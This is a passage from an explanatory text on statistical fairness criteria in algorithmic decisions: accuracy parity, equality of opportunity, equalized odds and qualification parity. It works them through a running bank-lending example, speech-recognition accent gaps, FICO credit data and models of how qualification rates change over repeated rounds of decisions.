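In the running example, the average reward is 0.16 in group 1 and 0.01 in group 0, so accuracy is 0.4 + 2 × 0.16 = 0.72 in group 1 and 0.7 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.72 in group 0. The bank cannot change p_i in this round, so any decision rule that increases its reward from a group also increases its accuracy for that group.

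Valdrighi and colleagues call the two sides' interests "aligned" and use this to explain why a simulated lender that pursued only reward had an accuracy gap of just 0.04, although its gap in equality of opportunity was 0.38. This explanation is incomplete. Their lender had a cost of 0.8, so it would refuse someone with a 70% chance of repaying, even though lending to such people is the correct decision more often than not. Trying to be right about everyone also raises accuracy without necessarily equalizing it across groups. High accuracy does limit the gap, since a lender that is right about at least 95% of every group cannot have a gap above 0.05. Below that level, the gap depends largely on how well the files predict the outcome in each group.

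Another of their simulations supports this. A school selects students for a course that prepares them for a Brazilian national exam. When the school pursued only reward and knew the applicants' social and economic background, its accuracy gap was 0.06. When it also knew their marks in three other subjects, the gap fell to 0.03. Valdrighi and colleagues explain that these marks make it possible to predict the result correctly for students in every group.

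Accuracy parity can make little sense as a measure of fairness when a profit-seeking bank has very poor information. Suppose the bank knows only each applicant's group, and c is 0.5. It lends to everyone in group 1, where 60% will repay, and to nobody in group 0, where 30% would. Its accuracy is 0.60 for group 1 and 0.70 for group 0, so group 1 appears disadvantaged even though all its members got loans. If 70% of group 1 would repay, the bank would satisfy accuracy parity exactly while still deciding purely by group membership.

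### When people want a correct answer

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, call a decision "polar" if one result is always better for the person concerned. Decisions about loans and jobs are polar because applicants want to be accepted. Paulus and Kent's medical examples include the allocation of donor organs, which patients want, and involuntary commitment, which they want to avoid. A patient who has a test, however, usually wants to know the truth. In such "non-polar" decisions, the patient and the doctor both want an accurate forecast so that they can weigh the benefits of a treatment against its harms. A correct negative result is then good for the patient too, which makes the utilities behind accuracy parity plausible.

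Paulus and Kent say that non-polar decisions don't raise fairness issues, because the interests of patient and doctor don't conflict. They use a separate term, "algorithmic bias", for models that work worse for some groups because of their design or data. But the interests of different groups of patients can conflict. A developer with a limited budget has to choose whose data to collect, and the patients left out get worse service.

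Accuracy parity matters in skin cancer diagnosis, for example. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of 18 studies, found that diagnostic accuracy tended to be higher for lighter skin than for darker skin. Overall accuracy is still a rough measure here, because a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Makhlouf and colleagues think the criterion suits a hypothetical disease for which treating a healthy person and failing to treat a sick one cause similar complications.

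Measured accuracy also depends on how well the records match the truth. Paulus and Kent point out that doctors find more thyroid and breast cancers in affluent communities, partly because they look for them more often. A model that learns from those diagnoses may direct screening towards people who already get plenty of it. The model could still appear equally accurate across groups, because evaluators would check it against the same flawed records.

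Whether accuracy parity suits face recognition depends on how the software is used. Someone unlocking a phone wants it to recognise them and keep strangers out. An innocent person whose photograph comes up in a police search cares only about false matches, and Makhlouf and colleagues recommend comparing false positive rates for this use. *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) warns that two systems with similar accuracy may distribute their errors across groups very differently. A more accurate system also doesn't necessarily have smaller differences between groups. In *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026), a recogniser called KP-RPE performed best on stills from security cameras but showed the largest differences on video.

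### Speech recognition and accents

Accuracy gaps became widely known through *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that the software was nearly perfect for lighter-skinned men and wrong about more than 30% of darker-skinned women. Accuracy parity fits more recent work on speech recognition even better, because a transcript has no equivalent of acceptance or rejection and the speaker just wants the right words.

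Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether accuracy gaps between English accents shrink as speech recognition improves. They ran 16 systems, released between 2021 and 2025 by developers including OpenAI, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, on eight sets of recordings that the developers had not used in their own tests. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

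The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between American and Vietnamese-accented English in readings from *The Little Prince*. It narrowed significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, the gap then grew with each of the most recent releases and returned to its historical average of about 9 points in the newest system.

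Newer systems were sometimes much less accurate than older ones, and the declines were larger for the minority accents. On one list of short sentences, when a later system did worse than an earlier one, the error rate rose by an average of 14.1 points for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, and 2.7 points for American speakers. The largest rise for the Nkore speakers was 65 points, from a version of OpenAI's Whisper to Meta's MMS, which was built to cover many more languages. Metzger and colleagues blame how developers test their systems. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports considered different accents, so a developer would notice a decline for standard American English but could easily miss one for other accents.

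The design overstates the gaps a typical speaker would experience, because it picks the worst accent in each set, sometimes from more than 20. With only 16 systems, a modest improvement could also not be statistically significant. But neither limitation explains why the declines were larger for the minority accents in all eight sets, and significantly larger in six.

### Equal accuracy through worse decisions

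A decision-maker can close an accuracy gap by making better decisions for the group with lower accuracy, or by making worse decisions for the other group, which helps nobody. The bank with an accuracy of 0.72 for group 1 and 0.66 for group 0 could pay for better information about group 0. It could also pick 27% of the applicants in group 1 at random, ignore their files and toss a coin for each, which would lower its accuracy for group 1 to 0.66. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality.

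A comparison of commercial speech recognisers shows how a real product can be equal and worse. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports these word error rates for speakers from the Pacific Northwest of the United States:

| System | Caucasian American | African American | Yakama | ChicanX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7% | 9% | 12% | 13% |
| Apple | 14% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
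| Google | 16% | 26% | 23% | 21% |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 23% | 35% |

IBM's system has the same word error rate for Caucasian and African American speakers, while Amazon's has a gap of two percentage points. Yet an African American speaker would be better off with Amazon's system, which gets 9% of their words wrong, compared with 21% for IBM's.

Worst-group accuracy, one of the measures in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), avoids this problem. It is the accuracy for the worst-served group, so reducing another group's accuracy cannot raise it. By worst-group error rate, Amazon ranks first with 13% and IBM last with 35%. However, the measure does not reflect how much better the other groups do. A bank with an accuracy of 0.72 for both groups would score the same as one with 0.72 for group 0 and 0.99 for group 1.

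## Equality of opportunity: equal acceptance among the qualified

The bank in the running example refuses 20% of the qualified applicants in group 1 and 40% of those in group 0. Accuracy parity tolerates this difference as long as other decisions offset it. Equality of opportunity forbids it:

P(A=1 | Y=1, Z=1) = P(A=1 | Y=1, Z=0)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced this definition and equalized odds, which extends the requirement to unqualified applicants. The bank fails both criteria, and it accepts 0.40 of the unqualified applicants in group 1 and 0.23 of those in group 0.

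### A perfect lender always passes

Hardt and colleagues proposed their criteria as a replacement for demographic parity, partly because a bank can satisfy demographic parity by choosing applicants carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it accepts the same share of both. This can happen without ill will if the bank has little data on the second group.

Demographic parity also rules out perfect decisions whenever qualification rates differ. A lender that could foresee every default would accept 600 applicants from group 1 and 300 from group 0. To reach demographic parity, it would have to reject 300 qualified applicants from group 1, accept 300 applicants from group 0 who would default, or do some of each. Under equality of opportunity, it could keep its original decisions, because they accept every qualified applicant in both groups. Accuracy parity and equalized odds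 also allow perfect decisions.

No lender predicts perfectly, but Hardt and colleagues argue that better predictions make their criteria easier to meet, so a lender that wants to be fair has a reason to improve its predictions.

### Correcting decisions with a lottery or a score

A lender can satisfy equality of opportunity by correcting its software's results, without rebuilding the software. The correction requires only past applicants' scores or decisions, their groups and their outcomes.

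Suppose first that the bank has only its yes-or-no decisions to work with and can change some of them at random. To raise the true positive rate in group 0 from 0.6 to 0.8, it could lend to a random half of the 660 people it refused, adding 60 who repay and 270 who default. With c at 0.5, this would reduce its reward by 105. It could instead lower the rate in group 1 to 0.6 by refusing a random quarter of the 640 people it accepted, losing 120 who would repay and 40 who would default. This would reduce its reward by 40. The method of Hardt and colleagues finds the correction that reduces the reward least, which here is the second. It lowers the bank's reward from 170 to 130 without benefiting anyone in group 0.

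The correction costs the bank much less if it has a score, because it can accept the most promising of the people it refused instead of a random selection. It sets a separate cut-off for each group. As the bank gradually lowers a group's cut-off, that group's true positive rate rises from 0 to 1, so the bank can reach any target rate in both groups.

Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because two rates have to match. One cut-off per group is usually not enough, since scores tend to separate the qualified from the unqualified better in one group than in another. Hardt and colleagues solve this with two cut-offs in a group. The bank accepts everyone above the higher one and chooses by lottery among those in between. In effect, the bank ignores some of what it knows about the group it can predict better.

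Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is close to the best possible prediction, the corrected decisions are close to the best possible fair ones. However, the bank must know each applicant's group when it decides, and using that information may be illegal. Zhang and colleagues give criminal justice as an example of a field where separate rules for each group might be prohibited.

### The most profitable cut-offs

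Without a fairness constraint, the bank stops lending at the same break-even probability, c, in both groups, though this probability may correspond to a different score in each.

With the constraint, the bank should still accept the most promising applicants within each group. If it accepted less promising people while refusing more promising ones, it could exchange some of them, reach the same number of qualified people and have fewer defaults. The remaining question is where to put the two cut-offs. Lemma 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives the condition that the best pair must satisfy:

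n_1 × (γ_1 − c) × f_1/g_1 + n_0 × (γ_0 − c) × f_0/g_0 = 0

- n_i is group i's share of all applicants.
- γ_i is the probability of repaying for an applicant exactly at group i's cut-off, so γ_i − c is what the bank expects to earn from that applicant.
- f_i is the density of group i's applicants at the cut-off, in other words how closely they cluster around that score.
- g_i is the same density among only the people whom the constraint covers. Under equality of opportunity, these are the qualified.

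The ratio f_i/g_i reflects how many applicants the bank must accept to raise group i's true positive rate by a given amount. By Bayes' rule, it equals p_i/γ_i, and the condition becomes

n_1 × p_1 × (1 − c/γ_1) + n_0 × p_0 × (1 − c/γ_0) = 0

The two terms must cancel, so if one cut-off is above c, the other is below it. The group with more qualified people has more weight, and its cut-off tends to move less.

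Suppose the bank currently uses a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups. It then raises the cut-off for group 1 to about 0.57, which excludes 100 people, 54 of whom would have repaid. It also lowers the cut-off for group 0 to 0.40, which lets in 75 people, 33 of whom will repay.

| | Group 1 before | Group 1 after | Group 0 before | Group 0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
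| Qualified people accepted | 480 | 426 | 180 | 213 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 160 | 114 | 160 | 202 |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Bank's reward | 160 | 156 | 10 | 5.5 |

If the bank raised both true positive rates by one more percentage point, it would accept 6 more qualified people in group 1, along with 4.5 more unqualified ones on average, and gain 0.75. In group 0, it would accept 3 more qualified people, again along with 4.5 more unqualified ones on average, and lose 0.75. The gain and the loss cancel, so this pair is the best and the bank has no reason to move the rates in either direction.

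The total reward falls from 170 to 161.5, so the bank keeps 95% of it, compared with 76% under the lottery. But the number of qualified people with a loan also falls, from 660 to 639. The constraint requires equal rates and doesn't fix how high they are, so the bank chooses the level that reduces its reward least.

In the proof, Zhang and colleagues assume that f_i/g_i never falls as the score rises, and state that equality of opportunity meets this condition. It does not, because the ratio is p_i/γ_i, which falls as γ_i rises with the score. The proof still holds because it only requires the product (γ_i − c) × f_i/g_i to rise with the score, and that product equals p_i × (1 − c/γ_i), which rises with γ_i.

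### The cost in American credit data

Hardt and colleagues estimated what each constraint would cost a lender, using 301,536 American FICO credit scores from 2003. FICO scores range from 300 to 850. The data cover Asian, white, Hispanic and black people. A person counts as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates, and 82% of people with that score do not default. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.82. Such a lender loses about 4.6 times as much on a loan that defaults as it gains on one that is repaid.

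| Policy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | the most profitable cut-off for each group | 100% |
| Race blind | one cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | equal acceptance among non-defaulters | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | equal acceptance among non-defaulters and among defaulters | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | equal acceptance overall | 69.8% |

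Ignoring race cost the lender almost nothing, but black applicants who would have repaid were still much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed this pattern. Equality of opportunity removed the difference for less than a quarter of the cost of demographic parity. Equalized odds cost more than twice as much as equality of opportunity, because the scores were most accurate for white people and the lender could no longer make full use of that accuracy.

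These percentages are better for ranking the constraints than for predicting a real bank's losses. A person who misses payments on some account may still repay a new loan, and at a score of 620 the chance of default on a new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues used the broader definition of default because it shows the difference between their two criteria more clearly.

They also argue that the constraint rightly makes the lender bear the loss from poor information. A lender that only maximises profit may decide that a small group is not worth studying, and qualified people in that group are then refused loans because the lender knows too little about them. Under equality of opportunity, the lender loses profit instead and can reduce that loss by collecting better data. The running example only partly supports this argument. The bank loses 8.5, but 54 creditworthy people in group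 1 also lose their loans, and they cannot improve the bank's data.

### Why the qualified have a claim

The moral case for comparing only the qualified is that refusing them is a mistake made at their expense. A bank that refuses someone who would repay denies a loan to a person who meets its own standard. If it refuses someone who would default, it has judged that person correctly and may have spared them a debt they could not pay. A lender with imperfect information cannot avoid all mistaken refusals, but it can control how the risk of them is shared. Equality of opportunity requires that qualified people in both groups face the same risk.

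This argument does not show that qualified people are more deserving. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* distinguishes merit, which is whatever helps an institution reach its goals, from desert, which people earn through their own actions. The ability to repay is a form of merit, but an applicant whose parents would cover a missed payment has not earned that ability. Qualified applicants can therefore claim only consistent treatment under the bank's standard, whether or not that standard rewards the right things.

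Qualified people who face the same risk of refusal can still suffer different amounts of harm from it. Ramnarayan (2018), in *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning*, points out that a wrongful refusal hurts a poor applicant more than a rich one, because an extra dollar is worth more to someone with less money. He proposes grouping applicants by income and weighting each mistake by the harm it does. If a refusal hurt qualified people in group 0 twice as much as those in group 1, a bank that refused 20% of qualified people in group 1 could refuse only 10% in group 0. This requires a reliable estimate of the harm a refusal does at each income, which is much harder to obtain than an acceptance rate.

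### The philosophical ideal

Philosophers used the phrase "equality of opportunity" for several different ideals long before computer scientists adopted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* arranges these ideals by how many influences on a person's success they rule out.

Formal equality of opportunity is the least restrictive kind. It opens positions to everyone and forbids selection by race, sex or family connections. A meritocratic version adds that the best-qualified candidate should get the position. Heidari and colleagues equate the formal ideal with removing group membership from the data. The corrected bank violates both versions, since it refuses people in group 1 with a 55% chance of repaying and accepts people in group 0 with a 42% chance.

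Bernard Williams showed why many philosophers want more than equal acceptance among the qualified. He imagined a society that chose its prestigious warriors only from wealthy families, then opened the competition to everyone and selected for physical strength. The wealthy still won every place, because the poor were too undernourished to be strong.

Under John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever social class they come from. The principle therefore also covers conditions before the selection, such as schooling and nutrition. Luck egalitarians go further and object to all inequalities that people are not responsible for. The economist John Roemer turned this idea into a method. He compares people by their rank among others in the same circumstances, on the grounds that nobody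 is responsible for the circumstances of their group.

Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants. Alice and Bob each have five years of education, Anna has three and Ben has seven. On the Rawlsian view, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects if education is what counts. On Roemer's view, Alice should have the same prospects as Ben, because she is the better educated of the two women and he is the better educated of the two men. Bob may then get a worse job than Alice.

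A bank that followed Roemer and treated the probability of repaying as effort would compare applicants by their rank within their own group. If it accepted the top 64% of group 1, it would also have to accept the top 64% of group 0, which would satisfy demographic parity.

### Translating the ideal into statistics

Heidari and colleagues connect these ideals to statistical criteria using the same measure of advantage as for accuracy parity, which is what a person gets minus what they deserve. The Rawlsian condition requires that, among people who deserve the same, the distribution of advantage not depend on the group. The luck-egalitarian version counts people as equally deserving if they have the same rank within their group. The resulting criterion depends on how one defines what a person gets and what they deserve.

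| What a person deserves | What a person gets | Resulting criterion | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as everyone else | the decision, A | demographic parity | Rawlsian |
| the same as everyone else | 1 for a wrong decision, 0 for a correct one | accuracy parity | Rawlsian |
| their qualification, Y | the decision, A | equalized odds | Rawlsian |
| the decision, A | their qualification, Y | predictive parity, for both accepted and rejected people | luck egalitarian |

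In the third row, a qualified person has an advantage of 0 if the bank accepts them and −1 if it refuses them. An unqualified person has an advantage of 1 if accepted and 0 if refused. Among the qualified, 20% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 have an advantage of −1, which violates the condition. The bank also violates it among the unqualified. Equality of opportunity, as Hardt and colleagues define it, covers only the qualified, so it is half of what this translation of Rawls requires.

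The last row looks odd because it assumes that people deserve whatever the bank predicts about them. Heidari and colleagues defend this assumption for some cases, such as drunk driving, where the law punishes drivers for the risk they take even though whether they have an accident depends largely on luck.

The translation of Rawls also depends on the strong assumption that people with the same Y are equally deserving. Rawls compares people with equal talent and ambition, but the ability to repay a loan also depends on inherited wealth, schooling and the local job market. In Williams's society, for example, judges who accept every strong candidate, rich or poor, satisfy equality of opportunity, and equalized odds too if they reject all the weak ones, but the poor remain as hungry as before.

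*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023) concludes that Rawls's ideal of equality of opportunity does not match the statistical criterion of the same name. It is closer to a form of demographic parity that should hold once people's opportunities really are equal. The paper adds that Rawls's principle governs access to positions in society, not the distribution of all goods, so it may not apply to loans. Even where it applies, justice requires more. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) points out that Rawls gives priority to basic rights and liberties. A lender that equalized its true positive rates by reading applicants' private messages would still be acting unjustly.

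The statistical criterion therefore falls between the philosophical ideals. It is stricter than the formal ideal, because the bank must compensate for knowing less about a group, even if that means using different cut-offs. It is much less demanding than Rawls's or Roemer's ideal, because it accepts the qualifications people have when they apply. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a middle view, on which decision-makers should discount differences caused by past injustice, and lists equal error rates as a rough statistical counterpart. The match is loose because equal error rates correct only for differences in how well the bank recognises qualified people, not for injustice that left fewer people qualified.

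### If the record of who is qualified is biased

One objection is that Y itself may be unfair. The records may be wrong about who is qualified, or they may be right about people whom past injustice has made less qualified. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and advise users to choose outcomes they can measure reliably. Heidari and colleagues stress the second, and accept criteria based on Y only after carefully checking whether people with the same Y are equally deserving.

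Wrong records have little effect on the measured true positive rate if the errors are random. Suppose the records wrongly list a third of group 0's 300 qualified applicants as unqualified. If these people are a random third, the bank accepted 60% of the remaining 200, so the measured rate is still 0.6. But if the errors fall only on people the bank refused, and the records list 60 of the 120 wrongly refused applicants as unqualified, the measured rate rises to 180/240 = 0.75 and most of the measured gap to group 1 disappears.

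Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that equality of opportunity can correct for random errors of this kind. Suppose the best possible policy would accept 100 people from group 0, of whom 80 would repay, but the records wrongly list half of those 80 as defaulters. The records then show 40 good borrowers and 60 bad ones, so software that minimizes errors on these records will refuse all 100. Under equality of opportunity, it cannot refuse everyone in group 0 without also refusing everyone in group 1, where the records are correct and refusing good borrowers would count as errors. With this constraint, the policy with the fewest errors on the biased records is also the best in reality.

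Equalized odds works less well here because the mislabelled people count as unqualified. A good policy accepts most of them, so the policy appears too generous to group 0. Blum and Stangl find that demographic parity also recovers the best policy only under narrower conditions.

Their proof assumes that both groups have the same true qualification rate, that the errors in the records are random, that the disadvantaged group is not too large and that the data are unlimited. They consider equal rates plausible in some settings, such as when two groups commit an offence about equally often but the police arrest one group far more. For the bank, equal rates would mean that 600 people in group 0 are really qualified and the records miss half of them. If the rates of 0.6 and 0.3 are correct, the result does not apply. A later paper, *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*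 (2023), also assumes that the strength of the bias is limited and that the best policy already has equal true positive rates.

Another response is to use a criterion that does not involve Y. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) recommends demographic parity, especially where reliable outcome data are hard to obtain and people want to be accepted. Demographic parity avoids relying on biased records but has the faults that Hardt and colleagues identified.

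None of this helps when the records are accurate and injustice has made fewer people in group 0 able to repay. A lender could reply that it did not cause the injustice and cannot undo it with a loan. *Relative notions of fairness* takes this reply seriously, noting that the middle view, taken to its conclusion, might lead a bank to approve a large loan for someone who cannot repay it. The reply is convincing for loans but weaker for jobs and university places. Employers and universities can teach people the skills they lack, so a criterion that takes Y as given assigns these institutions too little responsibility.

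### The unqualified

Critics can also object that equality of opportunity places no limit on how differently a bank treats unqualified people from different groups. A bank would satisfy the criterion if it accepted 80% of the qualified people in each group, every unqualified person in group 1 and no unqualified person in group 0.

The bank needs to justify being lenient with unqualified applicants from one group and strict with those from the other. The usual reply, that an unqualified person has no claim to a loan, explains only why the bank may refuse such applicants. If a loan benefits even those who default, the bank favours group 1. If it harms them, the bank exposes only group 1 to that harm.

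Bad loans cost the bank money, which gives it a reason to avoid the most extreme version. The corrected bank accepts nearly 29% of the unqualified in both groups, although the criterion doesn't require this. In the credit data, equality of opportunity made it easier for defaulters to get loans if they belonged to a minority. Some of them would have been better off without the debt, and a default can make it harder to qualify in later years.

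Equalized odds addresses the objection directly, but it disadvantages borrowers as well as the lender. Hardt and colleagues found that it made lending more cautious, so people in every group who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan. This makes it a poor choice for loans, where the main complaint is wrongful refusal. The case for it is stronger in criminal justice, where decisions about people who would reoffend can mean years in prison.

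### Same statistics, different causes

Hardt and colleagues call their criteria "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint distribution of groups, outcomes and decisions or scores. They do not depend on what the features mean or why the features predict the outcome. The same is true of accuracy parity, qualification parity and every other criterion derived from the expected utility formula.

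Hardt and colleagues construct two situations to show what such criteria can miss. In both, the two groups are the same size, and 88% of one group and 12% of the other are qualified.

In the first situation, the lender knows something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the group. The lender also knows the applicant's financial record, which depends on the group only through the ability to repay. The most accurate score uses both, so two people with the same record get different scores because of their group. Most people would call this profiling. A score based on the record alone satisfies equalized odds.

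In the second situation, the lender knows each applicant's wealth. Wealth alone determines the chance of repaying, and one group is richer. The most accurate score is wealth itself, which seems much less objectionable. Yet this score violates equalized odds. To satisfy the criterion, the lender has to subtract points from the richer group and add them to the poorer one.

Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that outcomes, groups, the most accurate scores and the corrected scores have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any oblivious test must therefore give the same result for the most accurate score in both, even though that score seems discriminatory in only one. Looking at the features does not solve the problem either without assumptions about what causes what.

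For this reason, Hardt and colleagues offer their test as a way to find problems that need closer investigation, not as proof that a policy is fair or unfair. The gap of 0.2 could arise because the bank penalises applicants for a feature that merely reveals their group, or because its files are less informative about qualified people in group 0. In the first case the bank should stop using the feature, and in the second it should look for better information. It cannot tell which case applies from the table of accepted and rejected applicants.

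## Qualification parity: a gap that one round of decisions cannot change

Equality of opportunity takes it as given that 60% of group 1 can repay a loan and only 30% of group 0. Qualification parity objects to that difference itself. It requires equal qualification rates:

P(Y=1 | Z=1) = P(Y=1 | Z=0)

The bank's decision, A, does not appear in this equation, so in a single round the criterion depends on the applicants and not on the policy. If 60% of both groups could repay, a bank that lent to everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0 would satisfy qualification parity exactly.

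The bank can influence Y through the terms of the loan. More people can repay $500 than $50,000, so a different loan could produce a different gap. But once the bank has set the terms, its choice of borrowers does not affect the gap in that round.

### A test for policies or a goal for society?

Qualification parity cannot distinguish a good policy from a bad one in a single round, as a test of policies ought to. Applying it also holds a lender responsible for a gap the lender may not have caused. A bank that opens in a town where group 0 has had worse schools and lower wages for decades would fail the test on its first day, before it had turned anyone away.

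The bank could close the gap among its applicants by advertising only to the prosperous members of group 0, but this would not make anyone better able to repay. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018) acknowledge this problem in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*. Their model fits both real improvement and a change in who applies, but they assume real improvement when they discuss equality in society.

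The case for qualification parity starts from what people hope fair decisions will achieve. According to Mouzannar and colleagues, non-discrimination is "rarely a goal in and of itself", and people who support affirmative action tacitly expect it to benefit society. In their paper, that benefit is "social equality", which means that the groups' qualification rates eventually become the same. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) points to gaps in wealth and home ownership that persist despite laws against discrimination in lending and housing. Such gaps could remain even if a criterion that covers only decisions were satisfied everywhere.

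A round of decisions can change the qualification gap only in later rounds. Valdrighi and colleagues list qualification parity among their static criteria, yet when they train a lending policy to satisfy it, they penalise the policy for the gap in the following round. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats long-term fairness as a requirement on people's circumstances, distinct from the traditional criteria. On this view, one can judge a policy by comparing the qualification gap it leads to with the gap another policy would have led to. That comparison requires a model of how people respond to decisions.

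### From one round to the next

Zhang and colleagues describe people's responses with four transition probabilities. T_yd is the chance that a person will be qualified in the next round, given their current qualification y and the decision d. For example, T_10 is the chance that a qualified person whom the bank refuses will still be qualified in the next round. Each probability reflects many influences, such as a person's willingness to make an effort, the burden of that effort and the support of their community.

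A group's next qualification rate is then

next p_i = p_i × [T11 × TPR_i + T10 × (1 − TPR_i)] + (1 − p_i) × [T01 × (1 − TNR_i) + T00 × TNR_i]

The first part counts qualified people who stay qualified, and the second counts unqualified people who become qualified.

This is the formula for expected utility again, with the transition probabilities in place of the weights. If a person's utility is their chance of being qualified in the next round, a group's average utility is its qualification rate in that round. Qualification parity in the next round is therefore a case of equal expected utility in this one, and the bank's decisions do affect it.

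The "leg-up" effect dominates if acceptance raises the chance for both qualified and unqualified people, and the "lack of motivation" effect dominates if acceptance lowers the chance for both. Here are invented numbers for each case, the same for both groups.

| Now | Decision | Symbol | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | accepted | T11 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Qualified | rejected | T10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
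| Unqualified | accepted | T01 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Unqualified | rejected | T00 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the leg-up case, the bank's present policy leaves group 1 with

480 × 0.9 + 120 × 0.7 + 160 × 0.3 + 240 × 0.1 = 588

qualified people out of 1,000. Now suppose the bank satisfies equality of opportunity by lending more to group 0. It accepts 240 qualified and 220 unqualified people there, instead of 180 and 160, which brings the true positive rate up to 0.8.

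| Effect | Policy | Group 1 next | Group 0 next | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | present | 0.588 | 0.348 | 0.240 |
| Leg-up | equality of opportunity | 0.588 | 0.372 | 0.216 |
| Lack of motivation | present | 0.532 | 0.412 | 0.120 |
| Lack of motivation | equality of opportunity | 0.532 | 0.388 | 0.144 |

Equality of opportunity leaves a smaller gap than the present policy if loans help people and a larger one if loans make them complacent.

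The gap shrinks from 0.3 in every row, but the bank's lending is not the only cause. If the bank refused everybody, the gap would still fall to 0.18 in both cases, because some qualified people would lose their qualification and some unqualified people would gain it. With these numbers, a loan raises or lowers anyone's chance of being qualified afterwards by 0.2, and the bank lends to 64% of group 1 and 34% of group 0. In the leg-up case, its present lending therefore adds 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 to the gap, which still narrows to 0.24.

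Equality of opportunity can also narrow the gap while leaving fewer people qualified. As worked out earlier, the bank satisfies it most profitably by lending to 540 people in group 1 and 415 in group 0. In the leg-up case, the next qualification rates are then 0.568 in group 1 and 0.363 in group 0. The gap is only 0.205, but 931 people are qualified in total, compared with 936 under the present policy.

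The results of one round can even be misleading about the long run. If the bank keeps the same true positive and true negative rates in every round, each group's qualification rate settles at a level where as many people become qualified as stop being qualified.

| Effect | Policy | Group 1 in the long run | Group 0 in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | present | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Leg-up | equality of opportunity | 0.56 | 0.54 |
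| Lack of motivation | present | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Lack of motivation | equality of opportunity | 0.46 | 0.48 |

In the lack-of-motivation case, group 0 eventually overtakes group 1 because the bank accepts fewer members of group 0 and so discourages fewer of them. Equality of opportunity now leaves the smaller gap, although it left the larger one after one round.

### What the theorems predict

A real bank would adjust its cut-offs as its applicants changed. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does so in every round, choosing the most profitable cut-offs that satisfy the constraint and ignoring later rounds. They prove that there is always at least one pair of qualification rates that would stay the same from one round to the next, but the rates may never reach such a pair. If lack of motivation dominates, a well-qualified population gets more acceptances, which make people less qualified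 and so lead to fewer acceptances, and so on. In simulations based on the COMPAS data, the rates oscillated under 29% of the transition probabilities where lack of motivation dominated and under none where the leg-up effect did.

Theorems 3 to 5 compare the resting points with and without a fairness constraint, assuming each policy has only one. "Features" here means the distribution of scores among people with the same qualification.

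| Theorem | Features | Transition probabilities | Dominant effect | Equality of opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | differ | produce equal rates without a constraint | either | creates a gap | creates a gap |
| 4 | same | differ | leg-up | never widens the gap | never widens the gap |
| 4 | same | differ | lack of motivation | never narrows the gap | never narrows the gap |
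| 5 | differ among the unqualified only | same | leg-up | narrows the gap | narrows or reverses it |

Theorem 3 covers groups that would become equally qualified if the bank maximised profit without a fairness constraint. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, adding a constraint does no harm. If the distributions differ, the constraint raises one group's cut-off and lowers the other's, so the first group gets fewer loans, the second gets more, and their qualification rates diverge. Zhang and colleagues think the distributions are more likely to differ in practice, but they also say that groups become equally qualified without a constraint only under specific conditions. The theorem is a reason not to assume that a constraint is harmless, but it has little bearing on groups whose qualification rates are far apart.

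Theorem 4 concerns groups whose equally qualified members get similar scores but respond differently to decisions. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, rich and poor students of the same ability get similar admission test scores, but after a rejection the rich can afford more preparation for the next attempt. A profit-maximising institution is stricter with the less qualified group, since the same score is weaker evidence of qualification there. Either fairness constraint makes it more lenient with that group, which helps the group if acceptance improves people's later qualifications and hurts it if acceptance makes them complacent. In both cases, the disadvantaged group never becomes more qualified than the other.

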